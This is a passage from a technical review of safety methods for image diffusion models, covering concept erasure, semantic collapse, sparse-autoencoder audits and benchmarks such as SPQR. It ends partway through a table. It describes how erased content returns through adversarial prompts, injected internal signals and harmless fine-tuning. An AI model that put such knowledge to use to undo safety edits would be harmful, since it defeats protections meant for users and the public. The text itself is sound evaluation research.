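The overall drop is too large to be chance. If scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With DES, the average on four GenEval categories also fell, from 60.8 to 56.7, and the score on 100 long prompts from DPG-Bench, judged by GPT-4o, fell from 56.1 to 44.5. All these scores come from automatic judges, and Yousaf and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but DES's own developers reported the fall in ImageReward.

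FID was misleading here because it improved while the model got worse at following prompts. CLIPScore was more informative than the paper's title suggests. Across the ten models in the full comparison, its correlation with TIFA is 0.97, and each point lost on CLIPScore corresponds to four or five points lost on TIFA. DES's one-point drop in CLIPScore was therefore a warning, but it looked negligible next to the base model's score of 26.5. Even when Ahn and Jung trained with L_unsafe alone, which ruined harmless images, CLIPScore was still 9.6.

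CLIPScore is less reliable for single images, and Yousaf and colleagues show cases where it gave a higher score to the image with the wrong colour or count. They also argue that it fails to detect the damage to food prompts, because DES's images score about 0.30 in every category. This evidence is weaker because it includes only the scores after tuning. Showing that CLIPScore failed to detect a decline would also require the base model's score in each category.

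Nearly all earlier work relied on the same measures. All twelve safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues list had been evaluated with FID, CLIPScore or both, and only SLD had also been evaluated in a human study. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) still evaluates images generated from harmless prompts with CLIPScore and LPIPS, which measures how much an image differs visually from the original model's output. LPIPS can show that tuning changed an image, but not whether the new image still fits the prompt.

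### Semantic collapse

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to what they call semantic collapse, in which the embeddings of harmless prompts crowd together and change neighbours. They measure the crowding with the spread of the embeddings. For B prompts whose embeddings zᵢ have length 1 and mean z̄,

S = (1/B) · Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖², and R = S_tuned / S_base

An R below 1 means the embeddings have moved closer together. Suppose there are only two prompts and their embeddings are at right angles, with a cosine of 0 and a spread of 0.5. If tuning raises the cosine to 0.2, the spread falls to 0.4 and R is 0.80, the same as DES's value over all the TIFA prompts.

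For the second change, they list each prompt's K nearest neighbours before tuning (N₀) and after (N₁), and compute the overlap:

J = |N₀ ∩ N₁| / |N₀ ∪ N₁|

If K is 5 and three neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain seven different prompts in all, so J = 3/7 = 0.43. If four stay the same, J = 4/6 = 0.67. The average for DES was 0.52.

L_safe does not prevent this because it checks each prompt separately. For example, the embeddings of "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" might be 20 degrees apart, and tuning might turn each 10 degrees towards the other. Each would still have a cosine of 0.985 with its old position, so the main term of L_safe would be only 0.015. But the two prompts would now have the same embedding, so the denoiser could not distinguish two dogs from three.

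### Is semantic collapse the cause?

Within DES, the categories whose embeddings contracted most also had the largest drops in TIFA score. The size of the drop correlated with R at −0.86 and with J at −0.90. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest drop.

With eleven categories, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about −0.54 to −0.96 for R and −0.65 to −0.97 for J, and a single extreme category such as food can strongly affect the result. The correlations also do not establish that crowding caused the accuracy loss, because R and J both reflect how much the encoder has changed. A category whose embeddings changed a lot would probably lose accuracy even without crowding.

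Comparing methods gives the theory mixed support. AdvUnlearn has a lower spread ratio than DES (about 0.72) and a much lower TIFA score, as the theory predicts. But its neighbour overlap is 0.50, almost the same as DES's 0.52, although it lost nearly three times as many points. Safe-CLIP, another text-encoder method, also fits the pattern, but its figures are doubtful because Yousaf and colleagues measured an FID of 33.4, while Ahn and Jung measured 17.5 on an almost identical base model. MACE lost 13.7 points by changing the denoiser, so collapse in the text encoder can't explain every loss.

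An experiment in which the researchers deliberately prevented the collapse is more informative than any of these correlations.

### SAGE

SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) adds two terms to the DES loss. The first, max(0, S_base − S_tuned), penalises a loss of spread but not a gain. The second takes each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder and rewards the new encoder for keeping the same pattern of similarities among them. A plain version of the second term also restored some unsafe content, and one attack succeeded 14.0% of the time. Yousaf and colleagues therefore shifted the new embeddings in the "nudity" direction before comparing them, which cut the attack's success rate to 2.8%.

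| Terms added to DES | TIFA | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| Spread | 74.5 | 1.1 |
| Neighbours | 76.0 | 1.7 |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2 |

SAGE's TIFA score is so close to the base model's 76.3 that the difference could be chance. Each term alone recovers most of the loss, which is much better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations. The terms might still work only by keeping the encoder closer to its original state. If so, raising λ in DES should work equally well, and Ahn and Jung had tried that. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, λ = 0.4 gave a CLIPScore of 26.1 and an attack success rate of 2.0%, while SAGE gave 26.3 and 0.9%. Preserving the relations between prompts therefore seems to help more than just keeping each prompt's embedding near its original position, although this comparison uses CLIPScore and takes its figures from two separate papers.

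The safety figure may be somewhat too favourable, because Yousaf and colleagues chose the number of neighbours using some of the same attack prompts that appear in the main test. The average attack success rate was 1.1% with 15 neighbours, 3.3% with 20, 1.4% with 50 and 4.1% with 75. This irregular pattern suggests that part of the advantage of 15 is luck.

### Newer models

SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on the slightly older version 1.4, which dates from 2022. On 2.1, utility as measured by TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded. A rival method, AlignGuard, kept about the same utility (75.9), but 36.5% of attacks succeeded against it.

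Ahn and Jung applied DES to four more recent models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1. CLIPScore fell by 0.2 or less on each, and by only 0.03 on FLUX.1. If each point of CLIPScore lost meant four or five points of TIFA lost here too, TIFA would have fallen by less than one point. But that ratio comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not apply to these models, which combine several text encoders. DES also protected them less well, with average attack success rates between 9% and 22%, which may partly explain why CLIPScore fell so little.

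Another way to protect harmless prompts is to freeze the whole model and attach a separate correction module. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) reports that one such module, SafePatch, made outputs safer while maintaining the quality of harmless images. The module requires extra computation for every image.

### Damage near the erased concept

How much removing a concept harms a model also depends on the concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods by erasing everyday objects. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four images for each, or 20,224 per model. CLIP and three question-answering models then checked whether the object appeared in each image.

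Before erasure, the objects that the methods were supposed to keep appeared about 92% of the time. Afterwards they appeared between 53% and 68% of the time, depending on the method and the checker. The drop was largest for objects similar to the erased one. In a test with four of the methods, erasing "cup" reduced the success rate for "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 48%. Checking only objects unlike the erased one would have missed much of the damage.

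DES shows no such gradient on average. Ahn and Jung found that CLIPScore fell by 0.84 on the quarter of COCO captions most similar to "nudity" and by 0.99 on the quarter least similar. DES may disturb the encoder more evenly, or CLIPScore may be too coarse to show the difference. Either way, a safety test for DES can't be limited to prompts close to nudity.

Saha and colleagues also found that attributes of the erased object moved to other things in the picture. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The second object wrongly took on the attribute about 36% of the time in the original model and 52% to 62% of the time after erasure. A test that only checks for a bird would pass that image.

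These losses are much larger than some of the TIFA losses. RECE lost only 1.5 TIFA points when it erased nudity, but about a third of the other objects when it erased an object. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, and household objects have many close neighbours among the other test prompts. The results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, so they don't give a rate for current models. They do show that a method that loses little when it erases one concept may lose much more when it erases another.

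## Concept erasure: removed or only suppressed?

Concept erasure edits a model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Its main attraction is that the edit is distributed with the weights, unlike a filter or steering at generation time. A developer can publish the weights with some confidence if erasure destroys the model's ability to produce the concept, but with much less if it only stops the model from responding to the concept's name. An ordinary test may give the same result in both cases.

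### Erased Stable Diffusion

The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could easily disable. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which cut the number to 134 with far less computation. It needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 short training steps.

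ESD starts with two copies of the model and freezes one. The frozen copy looks at a partly denoised image and estimates the noise twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the estimates is what the name contributes. Training teaches the other copy to respond to the name with the opposite contribution:

ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε*(xₜ, t) − η · [ ε*(xₜ, c, t) − ε*(xₜ, t) ]

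- c is the concept's name and xₜ the noisy image at step t.
- ε* is the frozen model's noise estimate and ε_θ the edited model's.
- η sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose the frozen model estimates 0.2 for one number in the image without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "church". With η = 1, the edited model learns to estimate −0.1 for "church". Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the difference between −0.1 and 0.2, so the prompt now steers the image away from churches. A larger η erases more of the concept but does more damage to others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of it and cut accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%.

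The formula constrains only the response to c. When a prompt describes a church without using the word, the result therefore depends on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoising network. It removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him. The other version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, and it also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

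Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes concepts permanently and that even a user with the weights cannot bypass it. In their object test, they erased ten object classes, one per model, generated 500 images of each class from a single prompt template, and ran a standard image classifier on them. The classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images on average, down from 78.2% before erasure. For churches the figure was 54.2%, because the model still drew the buildings, only without crosses. The test shows that the models seldom draw most of the erased objects when prompted by name, but it cannot show that the erasure is permanent, and erased concepts have since often proved recoverable.

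### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it, but may still be able to generate it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce images of the concept, whatever method is used to elicit them.

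A clean picture with no dog in it doesn't show whether the edit removed the model's knowledge of dogs or only suppressed it. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is gibberish. An edited model might therefore treat "dog" as a meaningless word while its knowledge of dogs remains intact.

The two mechanisms should lead to different substitutes. If the edit has disrupted the steering, the substitutes should vary, much like images made with no prompt. If the prompt still steers towards the concept but the model can't generate it, the images should consistently show a related concept. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of several edits and found roughly this pattern. ESD produced varied substitutes, while gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to be worse at the concept, often converged on one consistent alternative.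 They warn that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, so this test alone can't classify a method.

Lu and colleagues tested seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. When the prompt named the erased concept, classifiers found it in 0% to 4.4% of the images, so all seven looked successful. Other tests showed clear differences between the methods, but the method that appeared to erase concepts most thoroughly sometimes varied by test. Lu and colleagues conclude that the dichotomy between removal and suppression is "not absolute" and that evaluators should use several different kinds of test.

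Thorough removal also harmed unrelated concepts. Models treated with the three methods that left the least trace in one group of tests drew unrelated concepts correctly 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four methods. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) accept that early methods hid concepts and that deeper erasure does more collateral damage.

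Erasure is hard to judge partly because concepts have no agreed boundary. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. Chatthee and colleagues note that a developer could replace "Barack Obama" with "person" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the substitute should be. Until someone makes these choices, there is no correct amount of erasure to test a model against.

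### How papers report success

To test erasure, most papers still rely on prompts that name the concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) is typical. Its method rotates the weights that carry the prompt into the network so that the erased concept lands close to a substitute while other concepts stay nearly in place. It can erase 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. To test object erasure, the researchers generated 200 images from the template "a photo of the {erased class}" and classified them with CLIP. Averaged over five erased classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 98.07% to 4.61%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 98.7%.

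That is an excellent result on this test, but the test can't distinguish avoidance from destruction. The method looks more like avoidance, because a rotation redirects information without discarding any.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used a somewhat wider set of plain prompts, with five templates and 30 seeds for each of ten object classes. An object detector found the named object in 96.1% of the original model's images. After erasure the rate was 26.5% with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them, and Receler trains against prompts designed to defeat it. These methods clearly work on plain prompts, but they still fail on about one image in four to seven.

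*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects. The table collects results for ESD and UCE from five papers, all of which started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used prompts that name the concept. The figures are the percentage of images in which the judge still found the concept.

| Test | Judge | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, ten objects and three styles | Object and style classifiers | 1.0 (ESD-u), 3.6 (ESD-x) | 4.4 |
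| Wei and colleagues, 79 objects | Multi-label classifier | 10.3 | 17.4 |
| Gandikota and colleagues, ten objects | Image classifier | 12.6 (ESD-u) | – |
| Sun and colleagues, five objects | CLIP | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Weng and colleagues, ten objects | Object detector | 26.5 | 18.5 |

ESD fails on 1% to 26.5% of images, depending on the test, and its rank against UCE also changes. The papers differ in their concepts, prompts and judges, and perhaps in how they ran ESD, so the table can't show which difference matters most. The judge must account for some of the variation, because a classifier that picks one label for the whole picture can miss a small object that a detector would find. Classifiers can also fail before any erasure. The one that Gandikota and colleagues used recognised a cassette player in only 15.6% of the original model's images, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

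Averages also hide large differences between concepts. In the test by Sun and colleagues, UCE left a recognisable cat in 2.4% of images but a recognisable aeroplane in 40.3%. A developer who needs to erase one concept learns little from a method's average over five others. According to Wei and colleagues, most papers that propose a method test it on 7 to 20 concepts.

The judge usually changes with the kind of concept as well. Chatthee and colleagues use a face recogniser for celebrities, a nudity detector for nudity, a classifier with 1,119 artists' names for styles, and a vision-language model's yes-or-no answer for characters and products. Each is a reasonable choice, but a 5% failure rate for a celebrity isn't directly comparable to a 5% failure rate for a style.

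### When the prompt describes the concept

People don't always name what they want, so EMMA includes prompts that describe a concept without naming it, such as one about a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The erasure score is the percentage of images without the concept. For objects, the score of MACE, another method that edits the cross-attention layers, fell from 98.6 when prompts named the object to 70.5 when they used long descriptions instead.

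The unedited model also sometimes fails to produce the described object, so its score is needed to interpret these figures. It scored 5.7 with names and 23.2 with long descriptions. MACE thus reduced the object's appearances from 94.3% to 1.4% of images when the prompt named it, and from 76.8% to 29.5% when the prompt described it. These are relative reductions of about 98% and 62%.

For celebrities, a high score is little evidence of erasure. The unedited model already scored 92.5 on long descriptions because it rarely draws the right person from a description, so MACE's 97.6 is only a small improvement. Harmful content was the hardest domain. Even when the prompt named the category, the best method scored only 81.4, compared with 47.1 for the unedited model.

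### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor who has the weights can also look inside the network. While the network denoises an image, each layer represents each patch as a list of numbers called the patch's activation vector. A concept such as "horse" may be spread over many of these numbers, and one number may help represent many concepts, so the auditor learns little from reading them one at a time.

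A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc · (x − b) + b_enc ) ), and x̂ = W_dec · z + b

- x is the activation vector and x̂ the reconstruction of it.
- z is a much longer list with one entry per feature. ReLU turns negative entries into zeros, and TopK keeps only the K largest.
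- W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b and b_enc are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of activation that belongs to one feature.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error of the reconstruction. If the layer uses 1,280 numbers per patch and the dictionary has four times as many features, z has 5,120 entries, of which at most 32 might be active. Since so few can be active at once, training favours features that capture recurring patterns. A patch showing a horse in a field might activate one feature for manes and another for grass, though real features often match concepts less neatly. The features have no labels, so researchers find those for horses by comparing each feature's average activity in pictures with and without a horse.

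Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that sparse autoencoder features detect and locate objects reliably but work poorly for controlling the output. When they tried to erase horses by making the horse features strongly negative, the activations left the model's normal range and the images had severe artifacts. Weaker changes left the horses in place. They got better results by using the features only to find the horse, then overwriting those patches with others from the same image. An audit that changes activations faces the same problem, because an odd result may come from the change itself.

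### An audit of erased models

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to audit six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested each method on 13 concepts (four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity), for a total of 78 pairs of method and concept.

They first checked that the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. In about a fifth of the candidate cases, the edited model still drew the concept, so no deeper test was needed. Eleven pairs had too few usable cases, which left 67 pairs to audit.

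For each pair, they compared the two models on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model, so they could describe both models in the same terms, and looked for features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then built a fixed signal from the original model's values for those features and supplied it to the edited model without changing its weights or prompts. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more strongly than with the control, and in at least 20 percentage points more images.

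The researchers ran the audit twice, with different rules for choosing which layers to examine. The concept returned in 22 of the 67 pairs under one rule, in 37 under the other, and in 40 under at least one. Those 40 include 26 of the 28 pairs involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted material.

The total of 40 is probably an overestimate, because it takes the better of two attempts on the same test scenes. Earlier test results had also influenced some design choices, and Shi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. The detector could respond to fragments too, such as a frame filled with cat fur but no cat.

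They therefore ran smaller tests with the signal fixed in advance. The table shows how many images contained the concept. The human raters also required the rest of the scene to match the prompt. The last column covers a dog breed, the English springer, and a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell.

| | Cat erased with UCE, detector (of 48) | Cat erased with UCE, human raters (of 20) | Springer on FLUX.1-schnell, detector (of 48) |
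|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 16 | 26 |
| Edited model | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Edited model with random signal | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Edited model with concept signal | 7 | 10 | 11 |

In the exploratory test, the detector found a cat in 76% of the images for the same method and concept. In the fresh test, it found a cat in 15% of them, which is below the study's own 20-point criterion. The comparison slightly exaggerates the drop, because the exploratory test kept only scenes in which the original model drew a cat. However, the fresh test's rate rises only to a third when measured against the 21 cats that the original model drew in that test.

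The human ratings are the clearest evidence that whole cats can return, though they cover only one pair. The result on FLUX.1-schnell is weak because the concept signal produced only three more detections than the random signal.

### What an internal trace proves

When cats reappear in the edited model's images, this doesn't show that the word "cat" still produces them, because the signal came from the original model. In an earlier check, Shi and colleagues gave an ESD model a cat signal with a prompt for a dog. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with a random signal, so the signal can evidently introduce a cat that the prompt didn't request. They therefore claim only that the edited model responds to the signal, and leave open how much of the concept it has retained.

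The result is still evidence that erasure did not completely destroy the concept. The signal is the same at every point in the image, so it can't specify where the ears and legs go. If a recognisable cat appears in a sensible place, the edited network must have supplied much of that arrangement, although some of it could come from what the network learned about other animals. A useful comparison would be a model trained without images of cats. If the signal produced cats there too, the audit would provide little evidence about what erasure leaves behind.

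Even a convincing trace of an erased concept inside a model doesn't show how often the model will draw it. In the audited cases, the edited model did not draw the concept from the prompt alone. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls the network's internals, so a retained ability matters only if some user's prompt can trigger it. The company can make a sound claim about how rarely a concept appears without claiming that the model has lost it.

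The trace matters more when a developer publishes the weights and says the concept is gone, because users can then alter the model. This audit doesn't demonstrate a new risk by itself, because anyone able to run it already has the original model, which can generate cats without help. But the audit can refute a claim of complete removal, which clean images can't do, however many are generated.

### What a failed probe proves

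If a probe finds nothing, the result covers only the signals, layers and strengths that the auditor tried. For example, 18 pairs met the criterion only under one layer rule and three only under the other, so an auditor who had used only the less successful rule would have missed those 18.

The choice of features matters as much. On the fresh test's cat prompts, one selection method gave 8 detections and another gave 21 at equal strength. When Shi and colleagues compared the two models on identical noisy images, instead of letting each follow its own denoising path, only eight of the 30 selected features stayed the same. A list of "cat features" is therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned about cats.

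The autoencoder can also be the wrong tool for recovering some concepts, such as art styles. Sparse signals recovered the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in almost no pairs, but a signal built without the autoencoder recovered their brushwork in more pairs. An autoencoder trained only on the original model might also miss a concept that the edit has moved into a new activation pattern.

A probe's failure to recover a concept is stronger evidence that the concept was removed if the same probe succeeds on models known to have only suppressed it, and if several unrelated probes also fail. Even then, the result applies only to the audited weights, and people who download an open model often train it further on their own harmless images.

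## Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an open model after its release changes the weights, so the developer's safety tests no longer cover the model that people run. Even harmless training data can weaken the model's safety tuning.

### How people adapt open models

The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original table of weights W and learns a small correction to it:

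W′ = W + B·A

If W is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. B is 1,280 × r and A is r × 1,280, where r is called the rank. With r = 16, B and A together hold 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many as W, so people can share them as a small add-on file, separately from the model.

*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) counted more than 225,000 small add-on models on Civitai, a site for sharing them, and 97% were LoRAs. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of 221,304 models and other assets on the same site, of which 15% were flagged as targeting real individuals. *Stylus* (2024) sorted 76,000 LoRAs by purpose, after removing those labelled as sexual. Characters and celebrities made up 70%, mostly from anime and games, and styles made up 13%. The most popular add-on had 0.5% of all downloads, so a developer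 who tested the top twenty would cover at most 10% of downloads. These figures count files and downloads, so they don't show what share of images people make with adapted models.

The base models that people fine-tune have also changed, but much of the research on whether safety survives fine-tuning still uses Stable Diffusion 1.x. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, done for the UK AI Security Institute, of 63,288 image LoRAs on one large platform. FLUX models were the base for 68.7% of them, SDXL for 18.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4.0%.

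### Harmful images before and after

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unstable Unlearning* that erased concepts can return after fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by fine-tuning a model on harmless cartoon pictures after ESD, the erasure method described earlier, had removed nudity from it. The table shows the percentage of harmful images before and after fine-tuning.

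| How ESD changed the model | Later fine-tuning | Classified as unsafe | Nudity detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.2 → 13.6 | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.2 → 8.9 | 1.8 → 2.3 |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9 → 20.0 | 0.7 → 5.8 |

The safest version at release became the least safe after fine-tuning, so a buyer who relied on the release test would have chosen the wrong version.

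Kim and colleagues argue that fine-tuning undid the safety edit. When they subtracted the fine-tuning add-on from the original model's weights, the model produced less nudity, as one would expect if the add-on had learned the reverse of the safety edit. They also fine-tuned FLUX.1 on cartoons without artists' signatures. When prompts asked for signatures, the share of images that had them then rose from 3% to 25%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the return of a suppressed ability, but the new style may also have made signatures more likely, since drawings often have them.

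### The SPQR benchmark

SPQR, a benchmark released in November 2025 and later revised, tests many safety methods in the same way. Its name stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Its developers applied eleven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and smaller selections to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, SDXL and FLUX. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data:

- about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO
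- similar sets with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi
- about 5,000 artistic images and 5,000 medical ones

The researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights, only its cross-attention layers, or a LoRA. They gave each model harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, and used two automatic classifiers, LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet, to identify harmful images.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first column of figures is the percentage of harmful images before fine-tuning, calculated from the published safety scores. The other columns are robustness scores, where a higher number means that safety held up better. The last two columns are averages for fine-tuning all the weights.

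| Method | Harmful before, % | All weights, COCO | LoRA, COCO | Other languages | Art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | 0.726 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 1.2 | 0.726 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 6.4 | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SPM | 8.0 | 0.684 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
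| MACE | 0.4 | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| Scissorhands | 0.4 | 0.477 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 11.6 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

Low harmfulness at release did not guarantee robustness. STEREO and Scissorhands started below 1% but were less robust than RECE and UCE, which started at 6% to 7%. After fine-tuning on COCO, FID improved for all eleven methods, and the match between image and prompt did not worsen for any of them. Those measures alone would give no reason to suspect a loss of safety.

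Nine of the eleven methods scored lower after fine-tuning on captions in other languages than on English captions, but individual results vary a lot. Forget-Me-Not, for example, scored 0.710 after Spanish and 0.042 after Hindi. All the runs used one random seed, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. Fine-tuning on art and medical images did less damage than fine-tuning on COCO for seven methods, but more for the other four, including RECE and UCE.

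SPQR concludes that LoRA usually preserves safety better than full fine-tuning, although only six methods scored higher with LoRA and four scored lower. The comparison is also uneven, because the LoRA runs went through the data one to three times and the full runs ten to twenty times. The LoRAs had rank 8 by default, while Africa and colleagues found that 47% of the LoRAs whose rank they could determine had rank 16 and only 3% had rank 8. Raising the rank to 16 lowered UCE's robustness from 0.819 to 0.671 and SPM's from 0.571 to 0.398. The default results may therefore overstate how well safety holds up with the LoRAs people actually use.

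On FLUX, the most common base model in that survey, full fine-tuning on COCO left UCE with a score of 0.910 and ESD with 0.682, close to their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both again did worse with other languages, where UCE scored 0.630 and ESD scored 0.315.

### From drift to a score

SPQR calculates robustness from the drift, which is the change in harmfulness h:

drift = h_after − h_before

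robustness = 1 / (1 + exp(drift))

The total score is the harmonic mean of safety S, prompt adherence P, quality Q and robustness R:

total = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

If fine-tuning changes nothing, the drift is 0 and robustness is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A model with perfect scores on the other three measures would then score 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. It could score higher under this formula only if fine-tuning made it safer.

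The effect of a given drift depends on its units. SPQR defines safety as 1 − h/100, so h is a percentage and the drift is in percentage points. The table shows the formula's result when the other three scores are perfect.

| Change in harmful images | Robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Down 1 point | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Up 1 point | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Up 5 points | 0.007 | 0.03 |

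This scale is too sensitive to small changes and doesn't separate large ones. If a test uses 1,000 images and about 7% are harmful, the drift has a standard error of about 1.1 points from chance alone, enough to move the total from 0.80 to 0.60. But rises of 5 and 50 points both give a robustness close to zero.

The published scores don't fit the formula. SalUn started with 0.2% harmful images, so its rate could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, but its LoRA score of 1.000 would require a fall of at least 7.6. Measuring drift as a fraction doesn't explain the scores either, because robustness would then always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. RECE's score of 0.980 would mean that fine-tuning had made the model safer, but the developers report that applying RECE again afterwards recovered only 86% of its original safety level.

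Many of the scores would fit a simple exponential. For example, 0.980, 0.942, 0.869 and 0.726 are e raised to −0.02, −0.06, −0.14 and −0.32. Under such a formula, no drift would give a robustness of 1, which would explain SalUn's score. This is only a guess from the pattern. If it is right, the methods still rank in the same order on robustness, because both formulas give lower scores for more drift. But the scores can't be converted into numbers of harmful images without knowing the formula, so the before and after rates that Kim and colleagues published are more useful.

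The ranking by total score depends heavily on this choice of formula. Without robustness, the harmonic means of ESD, SPM, RECE and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 all lie between 0.940 and 0.950. With the published robustness scores for full fine-tuning on COCO, RECE gets 0.956 and UCE 0.940, while ESD and SPM drop to about 0.866. The totals also depend on how the other measures are scaled. The revised benchmark divides prompt adherence by the score of the unaligned Stable Diffusion 3, which raised UCE's total on SDXL from 0.621 to 0.930 with no change in the model. Quality is scaled between the best and worst FID among the methods tested, so adding a very poor method can raise the others' scores.

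### How reliable are the judges?

SPQR's developers had three people label 250 images as safe or unsafe, then compared the majority label with the automatic judges' verdict. The automatic judges flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that were unsafe with the share of unsafe images flagged, was 0.87. They did worst on violence, where they missed 17% of the unsafe images.

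These error rates can't apply to the main test, so they can't be used to correct its results. If the judges flagged 10% of safe images there, every model would appear to produce at least 10% harmful images, but nine of the eleven methods scored below that before fine-tuning. The 250 images were probably harder to judge than typical ones. The check does show that the judges broadly agree with people.

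The judges' errors could also distort the measured drift. If their error rates were the same before and after fine-tuning, the measured change would be 79% of the real change (100% minus the error rates of 10% and 11%). A rise of 10 points would appear as 7.9 points. Fine-tuning on drawings or medical scans could also change the error rates, and part of the measured drift would then come from that change. A human check of images from both stages could separate these effects.

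### Methods built to survive fine-tuning

*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResAlign, a safety-training method that estimates how later fine-tuning would change the model and adjusts the weights so that the changed model stays safe. Its weakness is that it relies on assumptions about what that fine-tuning will look like.

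SHACE, a newer method, chooses where in the network to make the safety edit. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Some heads barely change when people fine-tune the original model. In a model with an erased concept, the same heads tend to move back towards their original behaviour during fine-tuning, so an edit stored there is likely to be lost. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the edit elsewhere.

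They erased the concept "gun", then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog using three common methods. The table shows how often guns appeared, in per cent. The ranges cover the three methods, and the adversarial prompts come from an attack called UDA.

| Method | Standard prompts, before | After | Adversarial prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
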